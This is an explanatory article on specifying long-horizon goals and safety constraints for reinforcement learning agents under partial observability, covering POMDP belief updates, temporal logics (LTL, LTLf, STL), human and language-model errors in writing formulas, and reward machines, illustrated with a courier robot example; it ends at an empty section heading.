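# Specifying long-horizon goals and safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents under partial observability

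## Background: agents, hidden states and goals that depend on history

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by the numerical scores it receives. Specifying a long-horizon goal means stating which things must happen over a whole course of behaviour, in which order, and which must never happen. Computer scientists have long written such requirements for hardware and software in formal languages, and since the 1990s researchers have adapted those languages to programs that plan and learn. The work becomes much harder under partial observability, when the agent's sensors do not reveal everything that matters to its task.

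### Agents, rewards and the Markov property

In RL, an agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and A is a set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R gives the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Many authors add a fifth item, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

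"Markov" means that T and R depend only on the current state and action. Knowing every earlier state as well would not improve a prediction of the next state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The usual measure of its quality is the expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones shrunk by powers of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and that it favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

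Because nothing before the present state matters, the value of a state (the expected return from there on) obeys a recursive equation. For a policy π it reads

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Many of the standard algorithms rest on some version of this equation. A designer who knows T and R can solve for the best policy directly, at least when the states are few enough to list. RL proper covers the case in which the agent does not know them and has to learn from experience. Either way, some optimal policy looks only at the current state, so an agent in an MDP needs no memory.

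### A courier robot

For example, a courier robot starts in the hall of a warehouse. A shelf at one end of the hall holds a parcel, which the robot picks up when it reaches the shelf. A corridor at the other end is the short way to the depot. The robot must collect the parcel, carry it to the depot and never enter the corridor when its floor is wet. The floor has a 20% chance of being wet, and its condition stays the same for the whole run. A floor sensor reads "wet" or "dry" and is right 90% of the time, whether the floor is wet or dry. The state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the floor.

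People describe tasks in coarser terms than positions. A proposition is a statement about the environment that is true or false at each step, and the courier's task needs three: *parcel* (the robot is picking up the parcel), *depot* (the robot is at the depot) and *wet* (the robot is in the corridor and the floor is wet). The labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as L: S × A × S → 2^P. It takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the subset of the propositions P that hold. L returns {*parcel*} for the step that brings the courier to the shelf and the empty set for an ordinary step through the hall. Their example is a similar task in which an agent must deliver coffee in an office without stepping on the decorations.

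Supplying the labelling function takes considerable work. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that designers must either keep extending it for new tasks or build it from the start to cover every task anyone might set.

### Rewards that depend on history

Suppose for now that the robot can see the whole state, including the floor, and makes two runs on a dry day. In the first, it goes to the shelf, comes back through the hall, takes the corridor and arrives at the depot with the parcel. In the second, it skips the shelf and goes straight to the depot. Both runs end in the same state, with the robot at the depot and the floor dry. A reward that depends only on the current state must therefore be the same on arrival in both runs, so it cannot distinguish delivering the parcel from reaching the depot without it.

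Simple changes to the reward do not solve the problem. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the depot, discounting favours going there empty-handed, because that trip is shorter. If it also receives 1 for each step at the shelf, it does best to stay there, since with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 100. A policy that assigns one action to each state also fails, because in the hall the robot should move towards the shelf before the pick-up and towards the corridor after it.

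We can fix this by adding a one-bit flag to the state that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when *parcel* is true. "At the depot, flag 1" and "at the depot, flag 0" are now different states, so the designer can reward only the first, and the policy can turn in different directions in the hall depending on the flag. A second flag, set when *wet* is true, lets the designer withhold the reward if the robot crossed a wet floor while delivering the parcel. The enlarged process is an ordinary MDP, so the standard algorithms work on it unchanged.

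Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) gave an early general treatment of this idea in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. Such a reward is non-Markovian because it depends on the history of states ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ and not on sₙ alone. There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can list the reward for each one. Bacchus and colleagues therefore attached rewards to a finite set of logical formulas about the past, and the agent receives a formula's reward whenever the history so far makes that formula true. Their algorithm then labels every state with the facts about the past that future rewards depend on. They proved that the result is an MDP with the same dynamics and rewards as the original process, and that an optimal policy for this MDP yields an optimal policy for the original process.

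Recording the relevant history enlarges the state space by an amount that depends on the formula. "The goal has been reached at some time" adds one bit. In a world with four states, a reward for "Q now, and P two steps ago" expands the state space to twelve. A reward for "P exactly n steps ago" can require 2ⁿ different labels per state, because the agent has to remember at which of the last n steps P was true. Bacchus and colleagues observe that in some natural cases an optimal policy needs that many distinctions, so a better algorithm could not remove them.

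This is still the main strategy. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that transitions as well as rewards can depend on history, and that research on history-dependent rewards has mostly focused on building Markovian state representations rather than new learning algorithms. The memory is now often a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the task and outputs the reward. A cruder alternative is to score a fixed window of recent observations. Murphy cites a project in the video game Minecraft that did this because a single frame rarely shows whether the agent has carried out an instruction such as shearing a sheep for wool. A fixed window would not work for the courier if the trip from shelf to depot took longer than the window covers.

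Much of RL rests on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this claim for Markovian rewards, which do not depend on history. They proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any such reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal, because a reward for single steps cannot penalise a combination of actions. A suitable reward does exist if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each beats the bad one. These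 results assume that the environment's states are fixed, so they do not rule out the remedy of Bacchus and colleagues, which is to change the state.

### Hidden states and beliefs

If the courier robot can no longer see the floor and must rely on its sensor, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The first four items are those of an MDP. Ω is a set of observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. Each of the robot's observations consists of its position and a floor-sensor reading, and the sensor's 90% figure is one of the probabilities in O.

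An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in all places that look alike. Some randomness in its choices helps a little, according to Kaelbling and colleagues, but acting well takes memory of earlier actions and observations. Such a record grows without limit. Fortunately the agent can replace it with a belief, the probability that it should give to each state in view of everything it has observed and done. No further detail of the past would improve its knowledge of the present state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

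b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the probability of each next state after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The courier's floor does not change, so the prediction step leaves the prior at 20% wet and 80% dry. Only the reading counts:

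| Reading | Floor wet and this reading | Floor dry and this reading | Probability of reading | New probability of wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dry" | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7% |
| "wet" | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69% |

A "wet" reading from a 90% reliable sensor leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the floor is dry, because dry days far outnumber wet ones and produce a good number of false alarms. If the sensor's errors are independent, two "dry" readings lower the probability of a wet floor to about 0.3%, while one "dry" and one "wet" reading cancel out and return it to the initial 20%.

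The prediction step matters when the agent moves without knowing where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells in which only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end stops the agent. The agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells. After it moves east once and does not see the goal, its beliefs in the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although it has observed only that it is not at the goal.

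The full belief preserves information that would be lost by storing only the most probable state. For the courier, the most probable state is "dry" at 20%, 2.7% and 0.3% alike, but the differences between these figures should decide whether another reading is worth the time. The full belief also restores the Markov property, as the flag did for the parcel. Replacing the states of a POMDP with beliefs produces an MDP, although one with infinitely many states.

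Some questions require only the belief support, which is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. The courier's support contains both "wet" and "dry" after either reading. No run of "dry" readings, however long, removes "wet", since each of them could be an error. If the sensor gave false alarms but never missed a wet floor, a single "dry" reading would rule out "wet".

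A reach-avoid specification requires the agent to reach certain states with probability one and never to enter certain others. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the fact that whether a policy meets such a specification depends on the belief only through its support, the set of states with nonzero probability. A courier at 2.7% and a courier at 69% are therefore in the same position, however differently someone maximising expected reward would treat them. The support is also easier to track in practice, because an agent can update it knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

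### The state of the world and the progress of the task

An agent can be uncertain about the state of its environment without being uncertain about its progress on the task, and vice versa. In the "cookie domain" of *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It knows that it has pressed the button and has not yet eaten the cookie, but it does not know where the cookie is. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a mining robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. It always knows its position but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it may reach the depot without knowing whether it has completed the task. Li and colleagues proved that such a problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose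 states combine the state of the environment with progress on the task, so the agent's beliefs cover both.

The courier can be uncertain about both the world and its own progress. If it can weigh its load, it knows whether it has the parcel and is uncertain only about the floor. If its gripper sometimes slips unnoticed, the first flag is uncertain too. Uncertainty about the world can also lead to uncertainty about progress. If the courier crosses the corridor after a single "dry" reading, there is a 2.7% probability that it has broken its rule, and it can't find out whether it did without further evidence.

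*Reward Machines* defines the labelling function on states, so it gives the true value of *wet*, which the courier cannot compute. *Learning Reward Machines* defines it on observations instead. The courier can always compute this version, but it gives only what the sensor indicates, including any errors.

How should a designer write down a task like the courier's so that a machine can check it and learn from it? Which guarantees are still possible when the agent cannot observe the floor or the progress of the task, and how much computation do they require? How much of what the agent loses through partial observability can it recover by planning with beliefs, by learning what to remember, or by having its unsafe actions blocked?

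## Writing goals and constraints in temporal logic

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached rewards to formulas about the past. Most later work describes the desired future instead, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an infinite sequence A₀, A₁, A₂, … in which Aᵢ is the set of propositions that hold at step i. Every run of the courier yields a trace, because the labelling function gives one such set per step.

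### The operators

The table follows the definitions in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues. The letter p stands for a proposition, and φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| p | p holds | p is in Aᵢ |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true at step i |
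| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

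Some of these definitions depart from ordinary English. "Eventually" includes the present step. "Until" requires ψ to happen, but φ may stay true afterwards. A formula with no temporal operator constrains only the first step, even if it reads like a general rule.

### The courier's task as a formula

In LTL, the courier's task of delivering the parcel without entering a wet corridor reads:

F(*parcel* ∧ F *depot*) ∧ G ¬*wet*

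The inner F *depot* applies from the pick-up step onwards, and this nesting puts the two events in order. The unnested formula F *parcel* ∧ F *depot* would also accept a courier that visited the depot before the shelf.

Suppose the courier picks up the parcel at step 1, crosses a dry corridor at step 2 and stays at the depot from step 3 onward. The trace is ∅, {*parcel*}, ∅, {*depot*}, {*depot*}, … At step 1 *parcel* is true, and so is F *depot*, because *depot* holds at step 3. This makes the first half of the formula true at step 0. No set in the trace contains *wet*, so the second half is also true, and the trace satisfies the formula.

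If the floor is wet, the same movements produce ∅, {*parcel*}, {*wet*}, {*depot*}, {*depot*}, … The first half of the formula is still true, but ¬*wet* is false at step 2, so G ¬*wet* and the whole formula are false.

The translation assumes that the courier doesn't drop the parcel on the way to the depot. *Parcel* is true when the courier picks up the parcel, and *depot* is true when the courier is at the depot, so a courier that dropped the parcel halfway would still satisfy the formula when it reached the depot. If that can happen, the designer needs another proposition for holding the parcel.

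### What a finite run can settle

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give the customary definitions: a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. For anyone supervising a running system, it matters whether a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that a property holds or fails, whatever happens afterwards.

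| Type | Courier example | Formula | Can a finite run violate it? | Can a finite run satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | never enter the wet corridor | G ¬*wet* | yes | no |
| Reachability | get to the depot | F *depot* | no | yes |
| Reach-avoid | get to the depot and never enter the wet corridor | F *depot* ∧ G ¬*wet* | yes | no |
| Recurrence | keep returning to the depot | G F *depot* | no | no |
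| Persistence | at some point, park at the depot for good | F G *depot* | no | no |

A courier that shuttles between shelf and depot forever satisfies G F *depot* (it always returns to the depot eventually) but not F G *depot* (it eventually stays there for good). If the courier only has to avoid the wet corridor until it reaches the depot, the designer can write the reach-avoid task as ¬*wet* U *depot*. A finite run can be enough to show that this formula is satisfied or that it is violated. Each of these formulas is true or false of a single trace, while the probability-one requirement in a reach-avoid specification applies to the agent's policy.

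A violation of a safety formula always appears within finitely many steps, so model checking (the exhaustive verification of a system's possible behaviours) can reduce to a search for one finite counterexample, as Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues note in *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*. A monitor for G ¬*wet* can raise an alarm at the first bad step, but it can never confirm that no bad step will follow. An alarm is never justified for G F *depot*, because a courier that has been missing for a thousand steps may still return infinitely often.

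The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "At the depot at least once in every 100 steps" is a safety property, because once the courier spends 100 consecutive steps elsewhere, nothing it does later can undo the violation. All of this assumes that the monitor can tell which propositions are true, but the courier cannot observe whether *wet* is true.

### Runs that end

LTL formulas are evaluated on infinite traces, but many tasks finish and produce finite ones. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, by Bauer and Haslum, describes a common approach in planning, which is to repeat the last state forever and evaluate the formula on the result. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) instead keeps the syntax of LTL and changes the definitions of its operators. F φ requires φ to hold at some step from the current one to the last, and G φ requires it at every step in that range. X φ is false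 at the last step because there is no next one, so LTLf also has a "weak next", which is true there.

Interpreting a formula over finite traces can shorten a specification. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues describe a philosopher who, if she wants ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(*wants* → F *eats*) is enough. In LTL, where traces are infinite, the specification also needs a proposition for melting and clauses stating that the ice cream melts, that it stays melted, and that she eats it first.

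A formula's meaning can also change completely between infinite and finite traces. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p)). Over infinite traces, it means that p holds at every other step. No finite trace satisfies it, since each p requires another two steps later. Recurrence (G F *depot*) and persistence (F G *depot*) also become equivalent on a finite trace, where both mean that the courier is at the depot in the last step. A designer who wants an endless patrol therefore needs LTL. For a single delivery, LTLf is simpler, and every formula is either true or false once the run is over.

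### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

A courier that passes a hazard with a centimetre to spare satisfies the same LTL formula as one that passes with a metre to spare. Signal temporal logic (STL) can tell them apart. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "distance to the depot < 1 metre", and its operators carry time intervals. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rules for a score called the robustness degree:

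- The inequality f(s) < d scores d − f(s), the margin by which it holds.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest score in its interval, and F takes the largest.

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the run violates it. In one example, a robot that drives through the middle of its target regions scores 0.3, while one that clips the edge of a region scores 0.05.

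Suppose the courier takes the long way round on a wet day. It must come within 1 metre of the depot in the next four steps and stay more than 0.5 metres from the mouth of the corridor throughout. If D is the distance to the depot and W is the distance to the mouth of the corridor, the formula is F₍₀,₄₎(D < 1) ∧ G₍₀,₄₎(W > 0.5), where the interval covers steps 0 to 3.

| Step | D | 1 − D | W | W − 0.5 |
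|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The F part scores 0.6, its largest margin over the run, and the G part scores 0.2, its smallest. The robustness is the smaller of the two scores, 0.2, so the run would still satisfy the formula if every distance were wrong by just under 0.2 metres.

If all time intervals are bounded, a finite signal is enough to evaluate the formula, as *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) notes. Before the run ends, a monitor can bound the final score. After steps 0 and 1 above, for example, it can place the score between −3 and 0.7 using only the fact that distances are never negative. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use such bounds during training in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*.

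Researchers disagree about whether an agent should maximise this score. Jones and colleagues argue that it usually should. When no policy can satisfy the specification, every policy has zero probability of satisfying it, so maximising that probability gives no guidance, but maximising average robustness still leads the agent as close to success as it can get. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, object that a few excellent runs can outweigh many failures. For example, a policy that scores 1 in 40% of runs and −0.2 in the other 60% breaks the specification most of the time, yet its average of 0.28 is higher than that of a policy that always scores 0.1 and never breaks it. This objection seems decisive for a rule like the courier's ban on the wet corridor, and Bozkurt and colleagues accordingly maximise the probability of satisfaction and use average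 robustness only for evaluation.

### Richer conditions and tasks that need counting

In LTL and LTLf somebody still has to program the labelling function that decides when *parcel* is true. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, move part of that work into the formula. They replace propositions with first-order formulas, which can contain variables, arithmetic and data types. In their warehouse example, "the robot is at the object" becomes

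(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ *weight* < 10

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (xₒ, yₒ) the object's position and i the object's identifier. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so a new task needs a new formula and no new code. The added power has a cost, because in the full logic some questions about formulas have no algorithm that always answers them. Olivieri and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to a fragment that still translates into a finite automaton.

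Another limit is that finite automata cannot count without bound, because they have a fixed number of states. No LTL formula can require a courier to deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected, whatever the number. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, which can put a symbol on top of the stack or remove the top one. For the parcels, the machine adds a symbol at each pick-up and removes one at each delivery, so an empty stack means that the courier has delivered every parcel it collected.

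Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and leave by retracing its path. The machine stacks each move on the way in, and on the way out it checks each move against the top of the stack. With four directions and up to 20 stored moves, a policy that reads the entire stack has about 1.5 trillion possible stacks to learn. But the top symbol alone determines the right move, which leaves five cases (four directions and an empty stack). The paper gives a procedure for checking when a policy can use such a shortened view without doing worse.

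### Formulas compared with rewards

The formula F(*parcel* ∧ F *depot*) applies to the whole trace, so it can distinguish a delivery from an empty-handed arrival, which a reward on the current state could not. Formulas can also require behaviour that continues forever, such as G F *depot*, which requires the agent to visit the depot infinitely often.

Temporal logic formulas can also express a prohibition without assigning a penalty to violations. Suppose delivery earns a reward of 1, the corridor route takes 15 steps and the long route takes 30. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards are 0.86 and 0.74. After one "dry" reading, the corridor has a 2.7% chance of being wet, so a courier that maximises expected return will cross unless the discounted penalty for a wet crossing exceeds about 4.5. After two "dry" readings, the chance falls to 0.3% and the penalty would have to exceed about 39.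 Whatever the finite penalty, the courier will cross if the risk is small enough. By contrast, only the long route satisfies G ¬*wet* with probability one.

The same absoluteness makes temporal logic a poor language for trade-offs. A delivery after 15,000 steps satisfies F *depot* just as fully as one after 15. All failures also count equally, which can have perverse results. Suppose the corridor were the only way to the depot. On a wet day, every courier would violate the specification, either by breaking the ban or by leaving the parcel undelivered. On a dry day, crossing at once would satisfy it. A courier that always crosses at once without consulting its sensor would therefore succeed with probability 80%, and no courier could do better. Most people would much prefer a robot that waits in the hall on a wet day to one that drives into the water, but under the formula both are equal failures.

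Designers can restore gradations from outside the logic, for example with robustness scores. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several reward machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

### Whether formulas remove ambiguity

Formal specification makes requirements precise in the sense that its operators have exact definitions and every trace either satisfies a formula or does not. *STLSat* (2026) describes tools that decide within seconds whether any signal could satisfy a set of STL formulas and, if not, may identify the formulas that conflict. But these tools take the formulas as given, and people make a surprising number of mistakes in writing and reading them.

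In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating short English sentences into LTL, the students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. Both groups made fewer errors translating LTL into English, at 23% and 15% respectively. The most common mistake in writing LTL was leaving out G. For the courier, that would turn G ¬*wet* into ¬*wet*, which forbids the wet corridor only at the first step.

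Other errors are harder to spot. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", several researchers wrote a formula equivalent to F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*), which requires a last red state but allows any number of earlier ones. In the later survey by Greenman and colleagues, participants recruited through a symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% of the formulas they wrote wrong, although some were under time pressure.

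Checking someone else's specification is no more reliable than writing one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a game of capture the flag with an STL specification, and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right 45% of the time on average, whereas answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants tended to answer "valid" and missed many of the plans that could lose. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the specification in English or as a decision tree did not detectably improve results. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

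Language models could write the formulas from English descriptions. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 5,900 English descriptions of 1,475 formulas, counting an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 63%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English description mattered much less. On instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48% correctly. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

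Reported accuracies of 95% or more on an earlier benchmark had suggested that translating natural language into linear temporal logic was nearly solved, but *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) built that benchmark from only 43 templates. Matching words to propositions is a separate difficulty. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested older models and found that they often produced well-formed formulas with wrong or nonexistent proposition names.

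Some of the failures come from the English descriptions. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the descriptions that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of their paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Saha and colleagues found ambiguous instructions in existing test sets. "First go to A, then to B" may mean that the robot must stay away from B until it has been to A, or that it must visit B after visiting A, even if it has already been to B. The official answers were consistently based on the looser reading. Saha and colleagues consider the stricter reading more natural, and for the stricter versions of two test sets they removed 60 pairs, 31% of the total, in which the two readings led to different formulas.

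Real rules are harder to translate into temporal logic than simple requirements. When Saha and colleagues gave four models simple requirements averaging nine words, all four produced equivalent formulas in 87% of cases. On sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, they did so in 25%. Agreement does not prove that a formula is right, but this much disagreement shows that the rules need a lot of interpretation before they can be written as formulas.

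The courier's formula also has the looser meaning. It accepts the trace {*depot*}, {*parcel*}, {*depot*}, …, in which the robot visits the depot empty-handed before fetching the parcel. Adding ¬*depot* U *parcel* would rule this out. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) propose software that settles such questions by example. It takes several candidate formulas, finds traces on which they disagree and has a person accept or reject each one. In a trial, participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL made a median of 8 judgements with three candidates and 13 with nine. The courier's designer would see a robot visit the depot, then the shelf, then the depot again, and would only have to decide whether that was acceptable.

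## Reward machines: turning a task into rewards

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a whole run, but a learning agent needs a reward after every step. A reward machine, the finite-state machine that tracks progress on a task, supplies these rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines in 2018, argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent given the structure of a two-stage task can learn faster than one that receives only the rewards.

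### The courier's machine

For a set of propositions P, a simple reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, in which the task is over.
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next state, depending on the current state and the propositions that are true at this step.
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward for the step.

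In the general definition, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over the environment's states and actions. The reward can then depend on details that no proposition describes, for example by penalizing the agent for using too much force.

The courier's machine has two ordinary states, "no parcel" and "parcel held", and two terminal states, "delivered" and "failed".

| Machine state | Propositions at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
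|---|---|---|---|
| no parcel | *wet* | failed | 0 |
| no parcel | *parcel* but not *wet* | parcel held | 0 |
| no parcel | neither | no parcel | 0 |
| parcel held | *wet* | failed | 0 |
| parcel held | *depot* but not *wet* | delivered | 1 |
| parcel held | neither | parcel held | 0 |

In the trace ∅, {*parcel*}, ∅, {*depot*}, the courier crosses a dry corridor. The machine stays in "no parcel" at the first ∅, moves to "parcel held" at {*parcel*}, stays there while the courier crosses, and moves to "delivered" at {*depot*}. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the corridor is wet, the third set is {*wet*}, so the machine moves from "parcel held" to "failed" and the run ends without any reward.

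Like the courier's formula, this machine allows the courier to visit the depot without a parcel. A designer can rule out such visits by adding a transition from "no parcel" to "failed" at *depot*. Unlike the formula, the machine stops at delivery, so the courier's later actions have no effect on it.

The ban on the wet corridor is also weaker than in the formula, because a courier that breaks it loses only the delivery reward. That loss is enough to deter a courier that can see the floor, since the long route earns something and a wet crossing earns nothing. A courier that has only its sensor will cross after one "dry" reading, because the machine adds no penalty for a wet crossing. For the rest of this section, the courier sees the floor and knows which propositions are true.

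### The product of environment and machine

The machine's rewards depend on history, so the agent has to see the machine's state as well as the environment's. In the product, each state is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. After action a, the probability of moving to ⟨s′, u′⟩ is

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function. The environment moves at random as before, and the machine then follows without any randomness of its own. The reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

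These two expressions depend only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state, so the product is an ordinary MDP with a Markovian reward. The machine state serves the same purpose as the flags that Bacchus and colleagues' method adds to the environment. If the warehouse has 50 positions and two floor conditions, the environment has 100 states and the product has 200, plus those in which the task is over.

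Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine attached, so any algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs also finds them for that environment. A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on history only through finitely many regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), this covers everything that LTL over finite traces can describe.

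### Learning several stages from one step

The simplest way to learn in the product is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way, by a fraction α, towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This works, but it wastes experience. A courier that wanders to the depot without a parcel receives no reward and learns only that going to the depot is useless at this stage.

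Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) uses each environment step to update its values for every stage of the task. It keeps a separate value function q_u for each machine state u. When action a takes the environment from s to s′, the algorithm looks up, for each u, the state u′ that the machine would have moved to and the reward r it would have given. It then moves q_u(s, a) towards r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′).

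The courier can start learning the delivery route before it has ever picked up a parcel. Suppose it steps from the dry corridor into the depot without a parcel, all estimates start at 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. For "no parcel", the reward is 0 and the estimate doesn't change. For "parcel held", the same step would have completed the delivery and earned 1, so the estimate rises to 0.5. On the next trip without a parcel, the courier steps from the hall into the corridor, where the step into the depot is now worth 0.5 for "parcel held". The "parcel held" estimate for the step into the corridor therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

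Counterfactual experience for reward machines (CRM) is a simpler version of this idea. It keeps one value function over environment state, machine state and action. After each real step from environment state s to s′, it generates one record for every machine state u. Each record contains s, u, the action, the reward the machine would have given, s′ and the next machine state. The learning algorithm treats all of these records as real experience. When the values are stored in a table, CRM and QRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs a network for each machine state, while CRM needs only one and adds the extra records to the stored experience.

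The invented records are valid because the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the machine state. The courier would have reached the depot from the corridor with the same probability whatever stage it was at. Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from behaviour produced by a policy other than the one it is improving.

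A third method from Toro Icarte and colleagues, hierarchical learning, trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt. It often learns quickly but can settle on a poor solution, because each lower-level policy learns to finish its own stage as soon as possible. If the warehouse had two shelves with parcels, the courier would go to the nearer one even if the other were on the way to the depot.

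### What the early experiments found

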